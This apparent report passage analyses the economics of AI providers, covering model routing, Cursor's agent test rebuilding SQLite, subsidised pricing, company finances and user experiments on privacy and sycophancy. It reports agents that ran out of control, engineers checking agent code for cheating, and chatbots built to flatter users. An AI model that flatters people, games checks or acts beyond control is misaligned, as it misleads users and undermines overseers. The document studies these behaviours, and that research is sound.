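Overall growth in AI spending has softened the effect of both. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that enterprise spending on AI reached $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but even if the market grew much more slowly than it estimates, a provider could lose market share and still increase its sales.

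### How routing divides a job

Routing software needs a rule for matching requests to models. The rule can be simple, such as sending translation to the cheap model, or it can use another program's estimate of how difficult each request is. If the chosen model fails or is unavailable, the software can pass the request to another model.

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tested a simple rule on a large job. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how its engineers had a group of AI agents rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. The work went as follows:

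1. Planner agents divided the job into pieces and made the main design decisions.
2. They gave each piece to a worker agent, with detailed instructions.
3. The workers wrote the code, while other agents reviewed it and settled conflicts between workers.
4. Cursor's engineers graded the database on millions of queries with known answers. The agents did not know about this test.

In two of the four runs, an expensive model did the planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the rest. In the other two, one model did everything. The databases from all four runs passed the whole test. Lin reports the highest and lowest costs, and The Decoder reports the other two.

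| Planner | Workers | Total cost | Saving compared with GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 87% |

When GPT-5.5 did everything, the workers cost $9,373 and the planners $1,192. With Anthropic's Opus as the planner and Composer as the worker, the workers cost $411 and the planners $928. Cheaper workers accounted for about 97% of the $9,226 saving. Planning used a small fraction of the tokens but made up more than two thirds of the new bill. A provider of expensive models can therefore earn most of the revenue from a job even when a cheaper model handles most of the tokens.

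Using a planner with a higher price per token did not help. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner because it used fewer tokens, but its workers used several times as many.

Splitting the job looks less impressive next to the Grok 4.5 result, which shows that Cursor could have saved 82% just by giving the whole job to a cheaper model. SQLite was also an ideal case for cheap worker models, because its manual specifies exactly what the program should do and a test can check the result automatically. Few business tasks have both a complete specification and an automatic test.

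Where mistakes are harder to catch, a sensible rule has to include their cost:

expected cost of a task = price of the attempt + chance of an error × cost of an error

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per task and gets 5% of tasks wrong, while an expensive one costs $1.00 and gets 2% wrong. The expensive model costs 90 cents more per task and avoids three errors in every hundred tasks, so it is worth buying only if an error costs the company more than $30. A clumsy reply to a customer may cost less than that, while a fault in the company's payment system could cost thousands of times more.

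### Whether the rules include safety

In this formula, the cost of an error includes only the cost to the company. A router that minimises the company's expenses will therefore factor in private safety as far as the company can measure it, but will leave out external safety unless a law, a contract or the company's own policy brings it into the calculation.

Three published sets of criteria for choosing models or hosts leave out resistance to misuse and how often a model deceives its user. Databricks ranks coding models by the share of tasks they complete correctly, the time they take and the cost per task. A calculator in Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* compares models by test score and cost per task. OpenRouter's software chooses between hosts mainly on price, speed and reliability. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* also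 describes performance and cost as the main considerations for many companies.

Private safety influences the choice in other ways. OpenRouter shows its customers how long each host keeps their data. NPR found that many American companies that use Chinese models do so through American hosts to keep their data in the United States. Cursor had meant to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive model in its SQLite test, but switched to GPT-5.5 because Sol's agents kept running out of control. Lin thought that Sol was unusually sensitive to the wording of its instructions and might have worked with different prompts. Cursor's engineers also read through the finished code after each run for signs of cheating, but they didn't do this to decide which models to use.

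Companies may also consider safety before any routing begins, when their security and legal staff decide which models to approve. At that stage, safety would probably work as a minimum standard. A provider that fell short would lose the customer, but far exceeding the standard would bring no advantage, because the router would choose among the approved models on quality and price.

External safety requirements may even have lost Anthropic some business. Nolan reported that in July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. OpenAI's Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, Kharazian blamed the weak demand on Fable's price and its data-retention requirements, which Kharazian said regulators had imposed. Anthropic's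 30-day retention rule had angered some customers, but nobody has measured how much the rule and the price each contributed to the weak demand. Fable is also meant for a narrower range of work than most models.

### Why some work stays with expensive models

The premium holds up best in programming. In October 2026, engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to Kharazian. The most advanced American models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of businesses' spending on models, slightly more than the month before. Customer-service teams' share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects these teams to favour cheaper and faster models.

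It is less clear that firms in regulated or high-stakes fields will keep paying more. Mistakes in legal work can be very expensive, yet Thomson Reuters and Harvey both adapted Chinese models for it. Both specialise in legal information and can train a model and check its results. A hospital or a small bank might find that much harder, and so have more reason to stay with an established provider.

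There are two main explanations for why buyers pay more when a cheaper model has similar test scores. The expensive model may be better in ways the tests miss, or buyers may trust the company behind it. If trust were the main reason, companies would keep confidential work with the provider they trust and send less sensitive work elsewhere. If capability were the main reason, they would keep difficult work with the more expensive model.

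The difficulty of the work seems to matter more than its sensitivity. Lindy's assistants read people's email, and Thomson Reuters' model reviews documents, yet both companies moved this work away from Claude. Demirer and colleagues found that, already in 2025, programmers used models close to the best available, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. The speed of the change in 2026 also points towards capability, because Chinese developers' models became much better within a year, while American companies probably did not come to trust those developers much more.

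Trust still matters, however. Companies can use a Chinese model through an American host without sending their data to China, so some buyers may not have had to decide whether to trust a Chinese provider. Many companies are reluctant to advertise their use of Chinese models because the subject is politically sensitive, according to NPR. Trust can also favour open-weight models, which give a company more assurance that a provider is not using its data to train a competing product.

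Comparing models from the same company removes most differences in trust. At their highest settings, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 70.5% on Cursor's benchmark at $17.32 per task, while its Opus 5 scored 70.0% at $8.23. A buyer who chooses Fable 5 therefore pays more than twice as much for half a percentage point and any advantages the benchmark doesn't measure. The low demand for Fable 5 in July suggests that few businesses will pay a large premium when a cheaper model from the same company is good enough.

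Switching costs are a third possibility. They can be mistaken for either of the other two, because an equally capable rival model may do worse until someone rewrites the prompts. Cursor had this problem with Sol, even though it was moving to a newer model from the same developer.

The evidence suggests that customers pay higher prices to a provider like Anthropic mainly because its models do difficult work well. A reputation for safety may help the provider get onto a company's approved list, but no study has shown that this reputation keeps customers from moving routine work to a cheaper model once one is good enough.

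Some customers have also stayed because they are not paying the full price. Comment.io, a start-up making a document editor for programmers and AI agents, uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model would not be worth two or three extra weeks of fixing mistakes. But he said that both companies' subscriptions currently provide tokens at a large discount, and that Comment.io would have more reason to consider Chinese models once the discount ends.

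## Subsidised prices: free tiers, flat subscriptions and discounts

Comment.io's discount on tokens comes with an ordinary subscription, and many people use AI for free. The reason for a rival's low price matters to a provider that spends more on safety. A rival can stay cheap indefinitely if it has learned to run its models more efficiently, and other companies can learn to do the same. Selling at a loss can continue only as long as somebody covers the loss, but that may be long enough to take a more careful provider's customers.

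### Why prices fall

Prices can fall because models become cheaper to run, because a provider offers a temporary promotion, or because money from elsewhere covers a lasting loss. It is often hard to tell which is the cause.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026 and gave efficiency as the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, had rewritten some of the software that runs OpenAI's models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments had also made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they reduce the cost of a token by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70), far less than 80%. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but Luna was only three weeks old, so its launch price could already have reflected those.

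The cuts were also uneven. OpenAI reduced Terra's price by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, although better serving software should help all three models. Competition explains this pattern more easily than software does. Axios noted that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, and Luna, as OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, was the most exposed. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that Luna now cost less than some of those Chinese models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

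Even so, OpenAI may not be selling Luna at a loss. If Luna launched with a margin of 73%, the rough median that Zhang and colleagues calculated for open-weight developers, then $1.62 of the launch price of $6 per million output tokens was cost. A 30% efficiency gain would reduce that cost to $1.13, just under the new price of $1.20. OpenAI has not published Luna's costs, so this shows only that an 80% price cut could leave a small profit.

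PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) points out that a price list can't show whether a price reflects better economics or a subsidy. Costs also depend on how busy the machines are. Computers read a model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and one read can serve many customers' requests at once. A price cut that brings more requests to underused machines therefore lowers the cost per token and partly pays for itself.

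A provider may lose money for a few weeks on a temporary promotion, such as the half-price offer on Terra and Luna, to win customers who stay. A careful rival can usually wait for the promotion to end.

Cross-subsidies that last are harder for competitors to wait out. OpenAI's subsidies come from investors and, increasingly, advertisers. Google has a profitable parent company and runs Gemini on chips it designed. The chips give it a cost advantage, whereas any search profits used to cover losses on Gemini would be a subsidy. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes to Gemini's prices. In China, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba are in a price war that Roytburg describes as brutal. Tencent and Alibaba both have large businesses outside AI that could fund their price cuts.

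### The arithmetic of a flat plan

Anthropic's Max subscriptions cost $100 or $200 a month, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment-research firm. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens. Leaving input tokens aside, the dearer plan costs as much as

$200 ÷ $50 per million = 4 million output tokens

At Fable 5.2's price of $40, the subscription breaks even at 5 million tokens a month. Subscribers who use less would save money by paying per token, while those who use more get a discount on the list price that grows with use.

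A provider can discount its list price without losing money, because the list price is normally well above the cost of serving the customer. The table below uses the $50 price and assumes, for illustration, that a million output tokens cost Anthropic $15 to generate.

| Output tokens used in a month | Value at list price | Subscriber pays, per million | Cost to Anthropic | Anthropic's gain or loss |
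|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | $200 | $15 | +$185 |
| 4 million | $200 | $50 | $60 | +$140 |
| 10 million | $500 | $20 | $150 | +$50 |
| 20 million | $1,000 | $10 | $300 | −$100 |

The subscriber who uses 10 million tokens gets 60% off, and Anthropic still makes $50. Anthropic loses money on a subscription only above about 13 million tokens, and the plan as a whole can be profitable even if some subscribers use more than that. For example, nine subscribers who use 1 million tokens each and one who uses 40 million would pay $2,000 in total and cost $735 to serve. The light users' fees would cover the loss on the heavy user, with no money from investors.

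Anthropic's customers as a group seem to pay more than it costs to serve them. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending includes the cost of developing new models, so serving customers must have cost less. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Sacra does not separate the cost of serving subscribers from the cost of serving customers who pay per token, so subscribers could be unprofitable even though the business as a whole covers its serving costs.

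Agents strain flat plans because they can keep working while the user sleeps. The sample coding session described earlier lasts an hour and costs $1.00 at Fable 5.2's list price. A programmer who runs two such sessions a day for 20 working days uses $40 worth of tokens in a month. An agent that runs such sessions around the clock for 30 days uses $720 worth. Anthropic has limited the use of other companies' agents under its subscriptions. Usage on that scale is a good reason for the limits, though they also steer subscribers towards Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code.

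Anthropic had less success in limiting its best model. In July 2026 it repeatedly postponed removing Fable 5 from its paid plans. According to Willison (2026), it had originally not committed to keeping the model there permanently because it wanted to see how much demand and computing power there would be. In the meantime, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, after which they had to buy credits or use another model. Then OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison considered in the same class as Fable, and temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit from three of its paid plans. On July 12, Anthropic extended access to Fable 5 for another week and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher than normal. Willison thought OpenAI was winning users simply because people could not be sure of keeping Fable.

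Although Anthropic was short of computing power, it extended its offer while a competitor was being generous. Both companies competed by changing usage allowances, which studies of token prices do not capture. OpenAI did this again on July 30, when it kept its subscription fees and quotas the same but made Terra and Luna use up less of the quotas.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic disclosed its finances in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It spent $5 billion on these short-term contracts,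 according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's reported net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable, so it doesn't show whether customers pay enough. Cash flow is more informative. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent on operations and equipment in the first half of 2026.

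OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but journalists have seen figures it gave investors. Dina (2026) compares them with Anthropic's in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
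| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |

Both companies' adjusted margins exclude share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Their revenue figures are also not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference is much too small to explain the 124-percentage-point gap in margins.

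OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting share-based pay. In 2025 it spent about $2.60 for every dollar, with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. The 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and that Cape Fear Advisors summarise in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The two ratios may not include the same costs, but OpenAI's losses seem to be shrinking relative to its revenue.

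OpenAI's customers do not have to cover all of its costs, so it can charge less than a company whose customers must. Its losses do not prove that it sells tokens for less than they cost to produce, because a provider can make money on every request and still lose billions developing its next model.

Roytburg reports that in early September, businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents. Part of the gap comes from which models customers choose, since Luna lowers OpenAI's average. OpenAI's average had fallen by 38% since the beginning of August and Anthropic's by 22%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking.

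Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This is slightly more than its operating loss, though the lower prices probably increased usage somewhat.

### Free users and advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described them as a "last resort". They appear in the free and Go plans. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue.

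The sum looks more useful when compared with the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so advertising earned roughly $1 per user per year. At the list price of GPT-6 Luna, now the cheapest OpenAI model, $1 buys 2 million output tokens, or about 4,000 words a day for a year. Advertising might already cover the cost of serving light users if OpenAI gives them a model that cheap. It can't pay for heavy use or for the development of new models.

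Advertising can also weaken private safety. A provider that earns money from attention has a reason to make its model flatter users, and one that earns money from sponsors has a reason to make it favour their products. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertisements, and promoted the pledge in a Super Bowl campaign. Paying customers or investors therefore have to cover the cost of Claude's free users. Anthropic can recover some of that cost if enough people will pay to avoid sponsored answers.

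### The value people place on AI

Free access has left a wide gap between what people say AI is worth to them and what they pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,491 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. It asked each AI user whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who accepted each amount gives an estimate of how much users value access.

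| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average monthly payment multiplied by the number of users and 12. By comparison, the paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 25.5% of people had a paid subscription.

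A provider could not collect anything close to $124.50 a month from the average user. About 12% of people would refuse even $500 to give up AI for a month, which pulls up the average, while half of users would accept about $11. The reported average and median together imply that a little over 40% would refuse $20, the monthly price of Claude Pro. The offers were also hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The paper also gives the 2025 median inconsistently, as $2.27 in two places and about $3.40 in others.

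For a single provider, the bigger problem is that the survey question was about giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who cancels Claude can still use ChatGPT or Gemini for free, so the most Anthropic can charge them is what Claude's advantage over the free alternatives is worth to them. That advantage may be small for most people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the average user may see the tools as close substitutes. The surveys therefore suggest that consumers could pay much more for AI if every provider raised its prices, but they don't show that consumers would pay more to a safety-focused provider.

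### Do subsidies starve careful providers?

Suppose two providers each spend $6 to serve a million tokens, and one spends another $1 on safety. If both sell at cost, the careful provider charges $7, which is 17% more than its rival. Now suppose investors cover $2 of the rival's costs. The rival charges $4, and the careful provider's price is 75% higher, although safety accounts for only a third of the gap. The careful provider can either lose customers or match the rival's price, at a loss of $3 per million tokens.

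An equal subsidy does not fully restore the careful provider's position. If investors give it $2 as well, it charges $5, which is 25% more than its rival, because the extra dollar for safety is now a larger share of the price. Subsidised competition also reduces the profit margins that could fund external safety.

On the other hand, investors also pay for safety work. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI before the company had a product to sell. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of that annually. A provider with reserves this large does not need revenue from current customers to fund its safety research.

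However, investors expect something in return for their money. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when it addressed investors. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI development, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* makes the related criticism that, to influence its rivals, Anthropic has to keep up with them in building the technology it considers dangerous and then hope that they copy its safety practices.

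Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from investors who want only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This requirement allows the directors to spend money on external safety but does not set a minimum amount.

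So far, subsidised competition has not left Anthropic short of money. It charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI, grew almost as fast from a larger base and made an adjusted profit. The argument applies better to a careful company that can't raise billions of dollars and would have to match subsidised prices out of its own revenue. Investors may be reluctant to rescue such a company if its caution makes it slower than its competitors.

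### If the subsidies ended

If investors stopped covering losses across the industry, OpenAI would have to change much more than Anthropic. At its third-quarter spending, OpenAI would need more than twice as much revenue to break even, excluding share-based pay. Anthropic would have needed only about 3% more revenue to eliminate its operating loss. OpenAI could not double its prices without losing many customers, so it would probably also spend less on new models, show more advertisements and reduce what free users and subscribers get. The price gap between the two companies would probably narrow, which would help Anthropic keep customers.

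Anthropic would still have a problem with its future bills. It has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay for the first year. After that it would depend on rapid growth, and it can't cancel most of its largest contracts. If growth disappointed, research that protects outsiders would be easy to cut, because customers would hardly notice. Safety features that customers rely on, such as confidentiality, would be less at risk.

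Google could go on using profits from search, so an end to investors' subsidies alone would strengthen its position against both companies.

Open-weight models that are already public would also stay cheap, since the companies hosting them do not have to recover training costs. Businesses such as Comment.io would then have more reason to move routine work to those models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also need money to train new models. If they could no longer afford to, open-weight models would gradually fall behind, and closed providers could charge more for difficult work.

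Many consumers would probably use AI less or accept more advertising before paying $20 a month. Providers could keep offering free plans by using cheap models, though with tighter limits.

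## Experiments on what users will pay for privacy, honesty and safety

To earn more from consumers, a safety-focused provider has to offer something that free plans lack. Privacy, honest answers and freedom from sponsored content are obvious candidates, and several recent experiments measure how much people want them. Nearly all the purchases in these experiments are hypothetical, and the participants are private individuals. Subscriptions of all kinds bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so the results may not apply to its main customers.

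### The price of privacy

The most detailed dollar figures come from Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). In June 2026 Zou ran a discrete-choice experiment with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. In each of six rounds, participants chose one of two hypothetical subscription plans or rejected both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou tied each choice to a task the person used AI for, so some choices concerned sensitive matters and others did not.

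Zou assumed that the utility of a plan, meaning how much a person likes it, is

U = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored + β₄ × price + ε

The first three variables equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, ε, is random and stands for everything else that affects the choice. If V is the utility without the random term, the probability that someone picks plan A over plan B is

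exp(V_A) ÷ (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Zou then found the coefficients that best fit people's choices. Human review and a higher price both make a plan less attractive, so β₁ and β₄ are negative. Dividing one by the other gives the price cut that would just make up for human review:

willingness to pay to avoid human review = β₁ ÷ β₄

Zou's results correspond to coefficients of roughly −0.46 for human review and −0.041 for each extra dollar. Human review therefore puts people off about as much as a price rise of $11.20 a month (0.46 ÷ 0.041).

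| Feature | Value per month | If the task is not sensitive | If the task is highly sensitive | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | little change | little change | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |
| Price | – | – | – | 38% |

The last column shows how often people named each factor as their main reason. They named price most often, but they also cared a good deal about who would read their conversations. They valued keeping human reviewers out nearly four times as much as keeping their conversations out of training, although training gets more attention from the public and regulators. Among the people most worried about their data, the values rose to more than $15 for keeping reviewers out and nearly $7 for keeping conversations out of training.

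The $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers comes to about $78 a year, compared with the roughly $1 per user that ChatGPT earns from advertising. If people would actually pay what they told Zou, a provider could match that advertising revenue by persuading about one user in 78 to buy an ad-free plan. But Zou asked about sponsored content inside the answers, which people may dislike more than separate advertisements.

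### Why the dollar figures are probably too high

People tend to offer more money in an imaginary purchase than in a real one, which economists call hypothetical bias. In Zou's equation, this bias would move the price coefficient, β₄, closer to zero, because people give price less weight when the money is imaginary. All the dollar values would then grow, because β₄ is their divisor. If real prices put people off twice as much as imaginary ones, the three values would fall to $5.60, $3.23 and $1.49. Their order would stay the same, so the ranking of the three features is more trustworthy than the amounts.

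Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. Some of those people presumably found both too expensive, so omitting those choices probably raised the values further.

Zou's estimates value the three guarantees at $20.63 a month in total, slightly more than the whole price of Claude Pro, which is hard to believe. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of AI users would have given up every chatbot for a month in return for about $11. It would be odd if the typical user would also pay $11 a month just to avoid human review. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a median and the other comes from a model in which everyone has the same tastes, but the comparison suggests that Zou's figure is exaggerated.

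Some people may not have chosen carefully. The coefficients imply that about 39% of people would pick a plan with human review over an otherwise identical plan without it. Hardly anyone can want strangers to read their conversations, so many of these people must have been indifferent or inattentive.

Zou works for Profound, an AI marketing company that may have a commercial interest in the findings. But the study explains its methods in detail, and Zou warns that the dollar figures are relative valuations, not market prices.

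In the same survey, more than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Even if everyone who had paid was concerned, fewer than a quarter of the concerned respondents had paid. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

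The 18% could understate how much people value privacy. Users can often protect themselves for free, for example by deleting their history, using a temporary chat or staying signed out. Many did not know what their assistant did with their conversations, and few have been able to buy a privacy guarantee separately from a better model. The figure could also overstate the value of privacy, because some of the 18% may have bought their plans mainly for other features. It records past purchases, and nobody has yet offered consumers Zou's three guarantees at randomly varied real prices.

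Even if these values are much too high, they could fund some safety work. A 5% increase on a $20 subscription is $1 a month, and the $2.97 for avoiding training would cover that even if it were nearly three times too high. But a provider can't collect the average value from everyone. Some users would pay nothing extra, and the provider would lose part of that group unless it sold the guarantee as an option.

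### Free plans and small budgets

Most consumers can stay on a free plan, so a provider that charges for privacy must first persuade them to pay at all. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,989 Americans judged AI products whose features varied at random. The products were for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance. Purpose affected demand most, with practical uses drawing the most interest and romance the least. Making the product free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance. Privacy also affected demand, but the way people interacted with the AI did not.

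Budgets for paid AI also look small. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people want to hand over to AI agents, found that people would pay a median of $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance, $3 for travel and $2 for mental health and emotional support. Zou's respondents valued freedom from human review most for highly sensitive tasks, at $15.24 a month. If the typical user would pay only $2 a month in total for emotional support, a provider could not charge that user a $15 premium for keeping it private.

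In the same study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, with an odds ratio of 1.52 for monthly payments. But among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount. These findings are correlational and concern trust in AI generally, not in one company. If the same pattern holds for individual providers, a reputation for safety would help attract paying customers but would not let the provider charge each of them more.

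Commercial opinion surveys are much weaker evidence than any of these experiments. A typical question is whether someone would pay more for an AI product they could trust. Respondents can say yes without having to pay anything, and the question leaves out how much more, what the company would do differently and what the customer would have to give up. Someone who would pay an extra 10 cents gives the same answer as someone who would pay $10. The company behind the survey may also sell security or compliance services, and can choose which results to publicise. Such surveys may show that people approve of safety, but a provider can't use them to set a price.

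Surveys can understate demand as well as exaggerate it. Participants in the study by Ash and colleagues thought other people were more interested in AI companions than they were themselves. The researchers attribute this to stigma, which makes people understate their own interest. People may be just as reluctant to admit that they like flattery, so asking them directly whether they want an honest chatbot probably won't show whether they do.

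### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

A better way is to let people talk to chatbots that differ in sycophancy, without telling them about the difference, and then ask which they would use again. Two research teams have done this and got seemingly opposite results.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People rated the supportive version about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

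Users in this experiment preferred a chatbot that told them they were right to one that told them they were wrong. Neither chatbot gave balanced advice, so the experiment did not test whether users prefer flattery to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the version they published in *Science* under the same title, and explain that people often took neutral responses as approval. The supportive chatbot was about as approving as leading commercial models, so the experiment compared something close to an ordinary chatbot with an unusually disapproving one.

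Disapproval also lowered ratings only fairly slightly. The reported differences imply that people gave the disapproving chatbot about 5 out of 7 for quality and 4.7 out of 7 for their likelihood of returning. The supportive version scored about half a point higher on each. No money was involved, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, started from an ordinary level of sycophancy and added more. They recruited 1,510 Americans and drew on 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Each person faced ten of them, as follows:

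1. The participant read the problem and said which way they were leaning.
2. In some problems they went straight to a decision. In others they first talked for a few minutes to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one.
3. They made their final decision, often with money at stake.
4. After a conversation, they rated how useful and enjoyable it had been, and chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one.

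One of these choices about the chatbot took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants. This gave people a weak incentive to answer truthfully, since at worst they would have one conversation with a chatbot they liked less.

The baseline chatbot supported the user's initial leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, and the more sycophantic chatbot did so in 77%. The extra sycophancy lowered average usefulness by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and enjoyment by 0.03 points. It also reduced the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, but this effect was only weakly significant. People had a much clearer preference for the newer of the two underlying models. The share who wanted the same chatbot again was over 5 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o, a difference more than three times as large as the effect of the extra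 sycophancy.

The flattery also made the advice less useful. Talking to the baseline chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. With the more sycophantic chatbot, decisions hardly converged. The small drop in ratings suggests that users noticed only a little of this loss.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. If sycophancy reliably won customers, competition should have increased it over this period. The experiment's baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than about three quarters of these models,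 so it was not unusually honest.

### Some validation, but not more

Both findings can be true if people like some validation and lose interest when there is too much. Suppose satisfaction with a chatbot is

100 − (v − 5)²

where v is the amount of validation and an ordinary chatbot provides 5. The ordinary chatbot then scores 100. One that disapproves of everything the user does (v = 0) scores 75, and an extra-flattering one (v = 7) scores 96. Cheng and colleagues in effect compared 75 with 100, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared 100 with 96.

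In this example, a chatbot that is slightly more honest than usual, with v at about 4, scores 99. A safety-focused provider offering it would lose hardly any customers, because satisfaction changes slowly near its peak. But neither experiment tested such a chatbot, and the real curve could be steeper below the usual level than above it.

Differences between the topics might also explain the results. Someone deciding how to invest wants to make money, and flattery makes that harder, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mostly want reassurance. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people were keener to consult the AI about problems with a correct answer than about moral ones. An honest chatbot may therefore be easier to sell to accountants than to people who want personal advice.

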